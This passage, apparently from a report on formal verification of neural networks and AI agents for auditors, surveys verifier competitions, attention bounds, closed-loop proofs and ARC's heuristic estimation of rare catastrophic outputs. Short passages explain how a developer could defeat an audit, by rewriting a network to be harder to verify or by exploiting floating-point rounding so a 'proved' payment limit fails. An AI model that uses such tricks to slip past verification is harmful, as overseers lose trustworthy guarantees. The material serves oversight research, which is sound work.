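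An auditor who receives a finished agent can't use any of this without retraining the model, so the developer has to plan for verification from the start. It is also unclear whether the approach can work for large models. When Mao and colleagues used intervals to train networks of 3 to 13 layers, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell. Widening the networks raised it only slightly. Language models have dozens of layers, and the payment limit has to hold for every invoice in the specification, not only for slightly altered versions of invoices the auditor has already seen.

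## What verifiers have proved about single decisions of real networks

The annual verification competition is the best measure of what these methods can do, because the organisers run every tool themselves on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams, one of which withdrew, and 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The 2026 edition compared 13 tools on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks (Ladner and colleagues, 2026). All the counts below come from that edition.

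A benchmark is a set of related instances, with time limits often between 20 seconds and a few minutes. It enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances (94 percent), proving the specification in 1,982 (59 percent) and finding a counterexample in 1,182 (35 percent). It gave one wrong answer and did not settle the other 208 (6 percent). It also settled all 245 extended instances. The table shows its results on seven of the regular benchmarks.

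| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Generating pictures of a car ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Photo classification, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photo classification, VGG-16 network | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
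| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photo classification, transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on the aircraft networks in 2017. Their checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 instances, taking at most 116 seconds per instance.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every specification for VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, though some of them let only a single pixel change. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five varying inputs. The transformers have about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest generator, yet more than a third of their instances remained unresolved.

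### How the choice of benchmarks shapes the scores

The winner's 94 percent depends partly on which networks were tested, so it is not the chance that a verifier could settle a question about some other network. Nearly a third of the regular instances come from the sentence classifiers, which have one hidden layer of 128 units, and without them the winner's share falls to 91 percent.

Benchmark proposers also select the instances, and their filters can raise or lower the scores. For the photo classifiers with 100 classes, they dropped images that a basic linear relaxation could verify. Another benchmark uses six networks trained to be verifiable. α,β-CROWN had failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions about these networks within 1,000 seconds each, and the proposer deliberately oversampled the slow and unsettled ones. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 chosen instances.

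Some benchmark proposers simplified their networks so that verification tools could handle them. The transformers have only two or three layers and use a simpler operation in place of the usual normalisation step. A benchmark on database software replaces a tree of small networks with a single larger one, because many tools don't support the step that chooses between networks. An auditor usually can't make such changes, because the verified network would no longer be the one the company runs.

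Most teams also tune their tools. NNV's developers, for example, choose a different sequence of methods for each benchmark. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately simple tool to show what an auditor without such expertise might achieve. It searches for a counterexample, then tries linear relaxation without splitting, and it settled 46 percent of the regular instances. The winner's advantage over it was mostly in proofs. The winner produced 1,982 proofs to the simple tool's 544, and found 1,182 counterexamples to its 1,007.

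One benchmark uses a network rewritten to compute the same outputs with more undecided neurons, which make it harder to verify. The two best tools still settled all 120 instances, but NNV settled only 57. A developer who wanted to frustrate an audit could rewrite a much larger network the same way.

### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer on the regular track. Of the 1,135 wrong answers, 955 came from one new tool, whose developer attributes them to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94. The organisers count missing or invalid counterexamples as wrong answers along with false proofs, so only some of these errors would give an auditor a false proof.

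α,β-CROWN's one error came on a benchmark designed to catch such mistakes. Its networks contain hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the 60 instances correctly, but the penalty put it behind a tool that settled 53 and left the rest open.

A verifier's errors are much harder to spot when nobody knows the right answers. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. But the benchmark's proposers had removed the images on which an attack succeeded, so they warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools. A program that always printed "proved" might have scored just as well. On another benchmark, of distorted handwritten digits, ACT was right about all 64 instances where the specification holds but wrong about 7 of the 8 where it fails. Its 200 proofs on the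 transformer benchmark may still be genuine, but the score is weak evidence that they are.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs networks, some with attention, whose robustness follows from a short calculation. A verifier that reports a violation on one of them must be wrong.

### Why attention is hard to bound

In attention, each score is a sum of products of pairs of numbers. Softmax turns a position's $K$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into weights:

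$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

The network then uses these weights to average other numbers. Raising one score increases its weight and reduces all the other weights, so a tool that bounds each weight separately allows combinations of weights that can't occur.

Suppose attention takes a weighted average of the numbers −1, 0 and 2, and each score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each weight then ranges from 0.155 to 0.576. A tool that gives −1 its largest weight and 2 its smallest gets a lower bound of −0.265. But when the weight on −1 is 0.576, the other two weights must be 0.212 each, so the average is −0.152.

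Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to compute the second number directly. Let $c_j$ be the numbers to be averaged and $y_j = e^{s_j}$. If every score except $s_i$ is fixed, the average has the form

$$\frac{c_i y_i + A}{y_i + D}$$

where $A$ and $D$ are constants. As $y_i$ grows, this fraction only rises or only falls, so its minimum lies at one end of the range. The same holds for every score, which leaves $2^K$ combinations of endpoints. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi then prove that if the $c_j$ are sorted from smallest to largest, some minimum gives the first $m$ of them their highest scores and the rest their lowest. The tool only has to try the $K+1$ possible values of $m$. In the example, the four candidates are 0.333, −0.152, −0.112 and 0.333.

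No sound method that uses only the range of each score can give a tighter bound than this. The remaining error comes from information the tool discarded earlier, such as whether two scores always rise together or whether the numbers being averaged change with the scores.

The method helps most when the scores are very uncertain. One experiment used small transformers that tell handwritten zeros from ones and split each image into 16 patches as tokens. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.03, ordinary linear relaxation certified 20.3 percent of the correctly classified images, and the new method certified 77.8 percent. With all ten digits, the figures were only 0.1 and 1.2 percent. In a model with one complete transformer block that classifies pictures of clothing, combining the new method with ordinary relaxation raised certified accuracy from 5.6 to 14.0 percent when pixel values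 could change by up to 0.02.

The new method still fails more often on longer inputs. In a test on artificial attention layers, it certified 18 percent of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3 percent with 8, 0.7 percent with 16, and none with 32 or more.

Liu and colleagues, whose work on transformers the previous section mentioned, tighten the bounds on the products inside the scores. Suppose $q$ and $k$ both lie between 0 and 1. Then $qk \le q$ and $qk \le k$, and the smaller of these two bounds is always the better one. A tool that propagates linear bounds can't use "the smaller of $q$ and $k$" directly, because it isn't linear. But it equals

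$$q - \mathrm{ReLU}(q - k)$$

and good linear bounds for ReLU already exist. Replacing the ReLU with the line $\alpha(q-k)$ gives the upper bound $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha k$, which is valid for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. An earlier method always used $\alpha = 0$. Liu and colleagues adjust $\alpha$ separately for each product, much as training adjusts weights, until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

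They tested the method on ten models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Eight have between one and six layers, and two are versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. In the specification, the list of numbers representing one word in a given sentence can move by a distance of up to $\epsilon$. The largest $\epsilon$ the method could certify was up to 3.6 times that of the earlier method with six layers, and up to about 2.7 times with TinyBERT. With one layer, the two methods differed little.

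### The distance to deployed language models

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, making it more than two million times as large as the transformers in the competition. It accepted up to 2,048 tokens of text, and current models accept far more. The models that Liu and colleagues verified also choose only once between two labels, while an agent writes hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before it.

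Verifiers have proved somewhat more about parts of a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of the attention inside GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. In the model's second layer, with inputs allowed to vary by 0.001, its method certified 47.9 percent of one type of query, compared with 0.2 percent for ordinary linear relaxation. The queries came from five text samples. The results describe how attention behaves near a known input and do not yet prove anything about which word the model writes.

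The sets of inputs that these proofs cover are as limiting as the models. Slightly changing the numbers that represent a word usually doesn't turn it into another word, so a proof about a small $\epsilon$ may cover no sentence except the original. A proof about all memos must cover very different texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that such proofs are feasible only if a compact rule describes the set, such as a pattern that every memo must match. If the set is every text of up to $n$ tokens, a sound tool that can only query the model must in the worst case try them all.

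Developers could also try to build models that react only weakly to any change in the input. The same paper objects that limits on sensitivity become very pessimistic across many layers and prevent attention from focusing sharply on one token. An invoice agent needs this focus because one extra digit can turn a $900 payment into a $9,000 one.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

A proof about average behaviour can be useful even when no one can prove a worst-case bound. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 proof strategies for a computer to carry out and applied them to models from 151 training runs.

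The simplest strategy is to run the model on every input, which gives its exact accuracy. Each input is four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are $64^4$ inputs, or about 17 million. Shorter proofs rely on an account of how the model works. Its attention gives more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the model copies the number with the most weight. A proof can check these two claims on pairs or triples of numbers, and there are far fewer of those than full inputs.

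The shorter proofs guaranteed lower accuracy for the same model. The guaranteed accuracy fell less when the proof relied on a more faithful account of the model. Most of the remaining drop came from small deviations between that account and the real weights. These deviations follow no pattern that a short proof could exploit, so the proof must assume that they all push the model towards a mistake, and these worst-case assumptions accumulate from step to step.

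Later work extended the approach to small networks that learned a mathematical group operation, a generalisation of addition. The resulting proofs took about a third as long to run as trying every input, and they guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. This is progress, but a threefold speedup would not make it feasible to check the $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of a language model. Each proof also depended on researchers first working out the network's algorithm, which nobody has done for a whole language model.

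### Proofs about exact numbers

Rounding can break a proof about exact arithmetic by far more than a fraction of a cent. The usual 32-bit format can represent only every eighth whole number near 100 million. Suppose a small network reads a number $t$ from the invoice and approves

$$500 \cdot \bigl(t - ((10^8 + t) - 10^8)\bigr)$$

dollars. In exact arithmetic this is always zero, so a verifier that reasons about exact numbers can prove that the network never pays anything. On a real machine that performs the steps in this order, $t = 3$ makes $10^8 + t$ round to $10^8$. The inner bracket becomes 0, and the network approves 1,500 dollars.

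Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but a dishonest developer could build one on purpose. Adding the same numbers in a different order can also change the rounding, so two machines with the same weights may produce slightly different outputs.

Ladner and colleagues fix the software versions and the processor on which they check counterexamples, but they concede that no such choice gives borderline cases an answer that holds on every machine. Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT, which finished third and gave no wrong answers, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. Many fast verifiers don't, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that most of their own certificates rely on standard floating-point calculations, although their theorems concern exact numbers.

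A more thorough solution is to verify the code that performs the calculation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs for this purpose, from single activation functions to whole networks, each with a known answer. For the payment limit, an auditor could instead prove a stricter limit, such as 990 dollars, and show separately that rounding errors can't add up to ten dollars. This requires only a rough bound on the rounding errors.

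### Properties that nobody can write down

A payment limit is easy to specify because the amount is a number in a fixed field. Honesty is not easy to specify, because whether the sentence "the goods have arrived" is honest depends on what happened at the warehouse and what the agent had reason to believe, and neither is part of the output. Any fixed set of permitted sentences would include lies in some situations or exclude true statements in others.

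The competition's sentence classifiers show that a usable specification can fall far short of the goal behind it. One addresses the requirement that a chatbot disclose that it isn't human. Its proposers took questions such as "are you a robot?", generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variation into 30 numbers. The specification requires a small network to classify every point in the smallest box containing these variations as such a question. A proof therefore shows only that the small network recognises questions whose numbers fall inside the box. It doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, phrasings outside the box, or the chatbot's answer.

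Another option is to use a second network to judge the output. In the benchmark with pictures of a car, no formula over pixels expresses "the car is 20 metres away", so the benchmark includes a network that estimates the distance, and the two networks are verified together. An overseer could attach a network that rates honesty. But the proof would show only that this network rates the agent's statements as honest, and a trained network can be wrong in ways that its developers don't know about.

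A newer specification format, introduced in 2026, can express properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. An auditor could use it to require that an updated model never approve a larger amount than the old one for the same invoice. If the old model's behaviour was acceptable, the auditor wouldn't have to define good behaviour from scratch.

### Verifiers and proofs written by AI

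AI already writes competitive verifiers. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, vibecheck, was built by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is also an organiser. They wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled 3,108 regular instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers.

That record is encouraging, but it comes from tests, and a verifier can contain a bug that no benchmark triggers. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) addresses this more directly. It uses language models to write the abstract operations that a verifier applies to each layer. Automatic checks search for possible values that an operation misses, and a measure of how badly it fails guides the next attempt. An auditor then needs to rely more on the checks than on the language model.

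A verifier could also output a proof that a simple checker can verify, as in proof-carrying code. The organisers name this as a long-term goal for the competition. General proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs step by step, aren't ready for this task. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down a network can crash a proof assistant, since even small networks may have tens of millions of parameters.

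Proof length is becoming less of an obstacle. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written for the proof assistant Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

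Better proof search could help an auditor considerably when a reasonably short proof exists but nobody has found it. An AI might notice that two groups of neurons cancel, or understand a network's algorithm well enough to avoid checking millions of cases. But under the standard assumption that NP and coNP differ, no proof system has short proofs for every safe ReLU network. When a safe network has no short proof, retraining it or restricting its inputs may be the only way to get one.

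Even with a better prover, somebody still has to judge whether the specification captures what the company means. An AI can draft a specification for "the agent is honest with suppliers", but a proof would be just as valid if the draft stated the wrong thing.

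## What verifiers have proved about sequences of decisions

An agent's run can go wrong even if each decision meets its specification, as when the invoice agent pays a 1,400-dollar bill in two instalments of 700. To rule this out, a verifier has to analyse the policy together with a model of its environment, which is a rule $f$ that gives the next state for every state and action. The state is the list of numbers that describes the situation, such as a car's position and speed.

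Most closed-loop proofs use reachability analysis. The verifier starts with the set $X_0$ of all possible starting states, pushes it through the policy $\pi$ and then through the environment model, and repeats this for each step:

$$X_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x, \pi(x)) : x \in X_t \,\}$$

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that computing the next set of reachable states exactly is generally intractable when the policy is a neural network and the environment is nonlinear. The verifier therefore computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If none of the first $T$ sets contains an unsafe state, no run of $T$ steps can reach one.

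### A ten-step example

Suppose a policy steers a car, and the state $x$ is the car's distance from the middle of its lane. The policy chooses a correction $u$, and the next state is $x + u$. A verifier for single decisions has shown that $u$ is always within 0.1 of $-0.5x$, so $u = -0.5x + e$ for some error $e$ between −0.1 and 0.1.

If the verifier keeps the link between $x$ and $u$, it can substitute one into the other:

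$$x + u = 0.5x + e$$

States in [−1, 1] then move to [−0.6, 0.6]. This range lies inside the first, so a car that starts in [−1, 1] can never leave it.

A verifier that doesn't track how $u$ depends on $x$ uses only their separate ranges, [−1, 1] for $x$ and [−0.6, 0.6] for $u$. Adding them gives [−1.6, 1.6]. This allows for a car at $x = 1$ that steers a further 0.6 outwards, although the policy would steer it inwards by at least 0.4. In general, a range with radius $r$ grows to radius $r + (0.5r + 0.1) = 1.5r + 0.1$.

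| Step | Radius with the link | Radius without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 0.201 | 69 |

The second calculation treats the policy's corrections as disturbances, so a policy that corrects more strongly gets a worse bound. Linear bounds avoid this because they express $u$ in terms of $x$.

With several state variables, the shape the verifier uses to enclose the possible states matters too. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around a fixed point. An upright square of starting states keeps its size as it turns, but after one step the smallest upright square around it has sides 1.41 times as long. If the verifier encloses the states in a new upright square at every step, the sides are 32 times too long after ten steps.

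*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its tool, CLIPPER, first computes an upright box for each step. Where the boxes are too loose, it calculates linear bounds that relate each state to the starting state, and it can split the set of states at any step. In tests on 12 discrete-time control problems, CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold. For a simple car model with four state variables, a proof over 50 steps took 79 seconds, compared with four and a half hours for an older tool. CORA, a tool that uses zonotopes, took 13 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA was faster because the set rotates as the car turns, which suits zonotopes better than boxes.

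### Invariants and barrier certificates

The car example needed only one step, because [−1, 1] is an invariant, a set of states that no run can leave. A verifier can prove safety for an unlimited number of steps if it finds a set $I$ that meets three conditions:

1. Every starting state is in $I$.
2. No unsafe state is in $I$.
3. From any state in $I$, one step leads to a state in $I$.

A run that starts in $I$ is still there after one step, hence after two, and so on. A barrier certificate describes such a set with a function $B$ that is at most zero inside it and positive outside. The three conditions become $B(x) \le 0$ for every starting state, $B(x) > 0$ for every unsafe state, and

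$$B(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(f(x, \pi(x))) \le 0$$

If the car is unsafe more than 2 units from the middle of its lane, $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ works.

A suitable set can be hard to find, even when the safety claim is true. Suppose the company caps the invoice agent's payments at 5,000 dollars a day, and the bank posts each payment some time after the agent approves it. The claim "posted payments total at most 5,000 dollars" meets the first two conditions but not the third, because a payment that is approved but still pending may post next and push the total over the cap. "Posted and pending payments together total at most 5,000 dollars" meets all three, provided the agent never approves more than what is left of the cap.

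Researchers often train a neural network to represent $B$. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes how the network first learns to meet the conditions on sample states, and a verifier then checks them on all states. If the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, that state is added to the samples and training continues. In the car example, suppose the car starts in [−0.1, 0.1] and training produces the set [−0.15, 0.15]. The verifier finds that a car at 0.15 can move to $0.075 + 0.1 = 0.175$, which is outside the set. Further training produces [−0.2, 0.2], which passes because a car at 0.2 moves to 0.2 at most.

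*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier works on many kinds of problems. The verifier checks the learner's output, so the learner doesn't have to be trustworthy, as in proof-carrying code. The learner can even be a language model, as in *LLM2Cert* (2026), where an automatic solver or the proof assistant Lean does the checking.

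The third condition concerns a single step, so the length of the run no longer matters. But the verifier has to use the environment model to check that step for every state in the set. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods for learning barriers and controllers together assume full knowledge of the system and rely heavily on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks.

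### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The ACAS Xu system tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn, and which way, when another aircraft approaches. A proposed version replaces its large lookup table with 45 small neural networks, each with six layers of 50 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues tested these networks in 2017, and their proofs concern single outputs. One property requires the network to command a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The two aircraft could still collide if the turn came too late or a later command reversed it.

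Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every command, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They also rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the networks, so one forward pass covers a whole grid cell.

Their method works backwards from collisions. It starts with a set of states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on the grid cells in that region and keeps the cells where the networks give the command that leads to the collision. It repeats these steps until no cells remain or it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart,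 beyond the system's range. If it reaches such a state, the rounded system can cause a collision from a legitimate start.

The first attempt covered all permitted speeds and divided the collision states into 1,267,200 parts. It usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying from the starting state without rounding also led to a collision. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

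Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe when the aircraft using it flies between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. At 964 feet per second, just below this range, the original system could cause a collision.

Simulation would probably have missed that collision, which happened while the vertical separation was shrinking. In 150 million random simulations of such encounters, the own aircraft's highest speed in any collision was 343 feet per second. Batches of 1.5 million simulations averaged 0.07 collisions each.

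The safety proof doesn't cover the original networks, but a developer could deploy them with the rounding step, and the proof would then apply if its other assumptions held. The method runs the networks on a grid instead of analysing their weights, so their size and design hardly matter. This is feasible because five numbers describe an encounter: the relative position in two directions, one heading and two speeds. Each additional variable multiplies the number of grid cells. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which combines backward and forward analysis, identifies this growth as a general weakness of reachability analysis.

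### The 2026 competition on neural-network control

The annual competition for closed-loop verification uses larger state spaces. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. The table shows how many seconds three of the tools took to prove selected specifications. A dash means the tool reported no proof.

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
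|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Driving to a target | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Stabilising a quadrotor's height | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | – |
| Driving around an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 | 135 | – |
| Driving around an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
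| Docking a spacecraft | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | – | – | – |

The obstacle and docking policies come from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. The robust version of the obstacle policy learned from whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the ordinary version. So training for verifiability can help with sequences of decisions as well as with single ones.

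The docking policy looked stable in simulations, but the set of reachable states that CORA computed "explodes over time". The policy's specification is also unusual because the permitted speed depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach could prove that the policy meets this specification only after halving the range of starting speeds.

Long runs are hard to verify even for simple systems. In the cart-pole task, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. The policy acts every 0.02 seconds, and the specification covers ten seconds, or 500 steps. The only reported proof came from CORA and took 227 seconds. It covered only 40 percent of the starting range in each of the four state variables, or about 2.6 percent of the full set of starting states by volume.

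The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, whereas verifiers for single decisions have handled a network with 138 million parameters. Progress has also slowed. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools that had also competed in 2025 proved and refuted essentially the same specifications as they did then, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

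### Decision trees that imitate a network

A developer can also replace the network with a policy that is easier to analyse. A decision tree chooses an action by applying a series of tests, such as whether the pole is leaning more than two degrees to the right. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained trees to imitate neural networks, with extra weight on the states where a wrong action does the most harm.

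One of their trees, with 31 nodes, played a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must stop a ball from falling off the screen. Five numbers describe the game's state. The tree played perfectly in tests, but the verifier found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one node. The verifier then took less than five seconds to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so the tree never loses.

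This proof applies to the tree, not the network it imitates. The network didn't make the tree's mistake, but the authors couldn't tell whether it made others. An auditor who verified a tree extracted from an agent would have to make sure the company then deployed the tree.

They also proved a three-node cart-pole tree safe in 1.5 seconds, but only for ten steps and with a simplified, linear model of the physics. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show in *VESPA* that a ten-step proof can miss later failures. They took six trees that almost always kept the pole up and proved each safe for the first ten steps. None passed for all 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. For another, 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states led to a failure. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding one.

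The verifier represents the states as boxes. Each question in the tree compares one variable with a threshold, so the verifier can cut a box exactly along the thresholds into pieces that each have a single known action. Only the physics needs approximation, which adds at most 0.02 percent to the size of a typical box per step. These errors still build up, because a box that slightly crosses a threshold produces an extra piece with a different action.

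When a proof fails, the method traces the violating states back to earlier ones and trains the tree further from those. It works well on a task in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. Before this extra training, the 12 trees provably reached the goal within 200 steps from an average of 55.7 percent of the starting regions. After at most five rounds of training, König and colleagues had complete proofs in 53 of 60 runs. Without the traced-back states, the same procedure succeeded in 46.

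On cart-pole, the extra training raised the average number of steps the verifier could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The verifier never reached 200 steps, and it ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs. The training also made the trees worse at keeping the pole up for long, lowering their average score from 496 to 423 out of 500.

### How far a proof depends on the environment model

The same weights can be safe in one model of the environment and unsafe in another. One competition benchmark requires a policy to bring a pendulum into a certain range of angles within half a second and keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the policy does this if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the policy as reacting continuously, and in that model the policy fails. Akinwande and colleagues report that it also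 fails when the physics advances in discrete steps. An overseer therefore has to check that the model matches the real machine, because a verifier can't.

The environment also includes people. Another benchmark uses a relative of ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend but leaves the exact acceleration to the pilot. For one starting climb rate, the tools proved ten steps safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but the aircraft come too close if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

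A model can allow for such uncertainty by including every acceleration the pilot might choose, much as the error $e$ in the car example covers every correction within 0.1 of $-0.5x$. The proof then holds in more environments, but the sets grow faster. A verifier cannot compute these sets without a model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues' decision tree won every test game of the original Pong, but they could not verify that it always wins because they had no model of the game. They could only measure how much a state could change before the tree chose a different action.

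### What an agent on the internet lacks

In all these successes, the state consists of at most 12 numbers, a known rule gives the next state, and the specification is a condition on those numbers. An invoice agent with internet access may have a specification but neither a small state nor a known rule for the next one. Some of its specifications, such as "total payments today stay below 5,000 dollars", are as easy to write down as a safe distance between two cars, but others, such as "the agent treats suppliers honestly", are harder.

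The agent's state includes everything that can affect its later actions: its instructions, the conversation so far, its saved notes, the mailbox and any web page it may open. Even one short memo could be written in more ways than any tool could try.

The agent's memory poses a separate problem for verifiers. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that verifying a policy with memory requires knowing which memory contents a real history could produce. Standard methods also include impossible contents, which leads to false alarms. The survey lists transformers as an open problem too, partly because they process histories of varying length.

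No one has a rule for what a supplier will write back or what a web page will contain tomorrow. Verifiers can check a language model in a small, fully known environment by exploring every situation it can reach. On the internet, the only assumption that is certainly sound may be that any text can arrive at any time, which removes most of the connection between one observation and the next. The equivalent for the quadrotor would be to assume that it could jump to any position between two commands, and no policy could pass verification under that assumption.

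Some invariants hold even under this assumption. For example, the claim about posted and pending payments holds if the harness keeps the running total itself and blocks any payment that would exceed the cap. The auditor can then prove the claim from the harness code alone, as with the limit on single payments.

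## Estimating behaviour from weights without a guarantee

An auditor who can't prove that the invoice agent always keeps to its limit may settle for knowing how often the agent would break it. One violation in a thousand invoices would rule the agent out, while one in a trillion might be acceptable. Testing can establish a rate of one in a thousand but not one in a trillion, because nobody can run the agent that many times.

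A mechanistic estimate of a network's average behaviour is deduced from its weights instead of inferred from sampled outputs. Because it comes without a guarantee, it can rely on unrelated terms mostly cancelling, whereas a sound bound has to allow for all of them adding up.

### Assuming independence until there is a reason not to

*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, develops this idea by studying heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument starts from the assumption that quantities are independent, and the estimate is revised when someone points out a connection. Unlike a proof, it can be overturned by new considerations.

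ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on these methods.) A circuit reads three random bits and computes

$$(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) \text{ and } (x_2 \text{ and } x_3)$$

Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives $1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/16$. The correct answer is $1/8$, because both brackets use $x_2$. An overseer can correct the estimate with an argument based on this shared bit, without running the circuit.

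ARC wants to apply such reasoning to catastrophes. Suppose a second program checks a model's outputs and flags one as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each holds in one case in a million, the program flags an output with probability $10^{-18}$. Estimating that probability directly by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

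In the same example, if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million. That is a trillion times higher than the estimate, but measuring each condition separately would give the same results either way.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that some mechanistic estimator always does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ is one part of the input, called the context, and $x$ is the rest. For the invoice agent, $c$ could be the supplier's details and $x$ everything else on the invoice. Sampling runs the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random values of $x$ and averages the outputs, so its expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of a single output.

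The principle says that every architecture has an estimator $\mathbb{G}$ that does as well on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr]$$

The estimator may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ forward passes. It also receives $\pi$, an explanation of the network's structure that is at most a constant factor longer than the weights. ARC doesn't expect people to understand $\pi$, which would be written in a formal language for an algorithm to use.

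Without the context $c$, $\pi$ could just contain the average output for the estimator to copy. Including $c$ prevents this because a short explanation can't list the answers for an enormous number of contexts. The error only has to be small on average over contexts, because a single context might contain a program for the network to run, and $\pi$ can't explain every program in advance.

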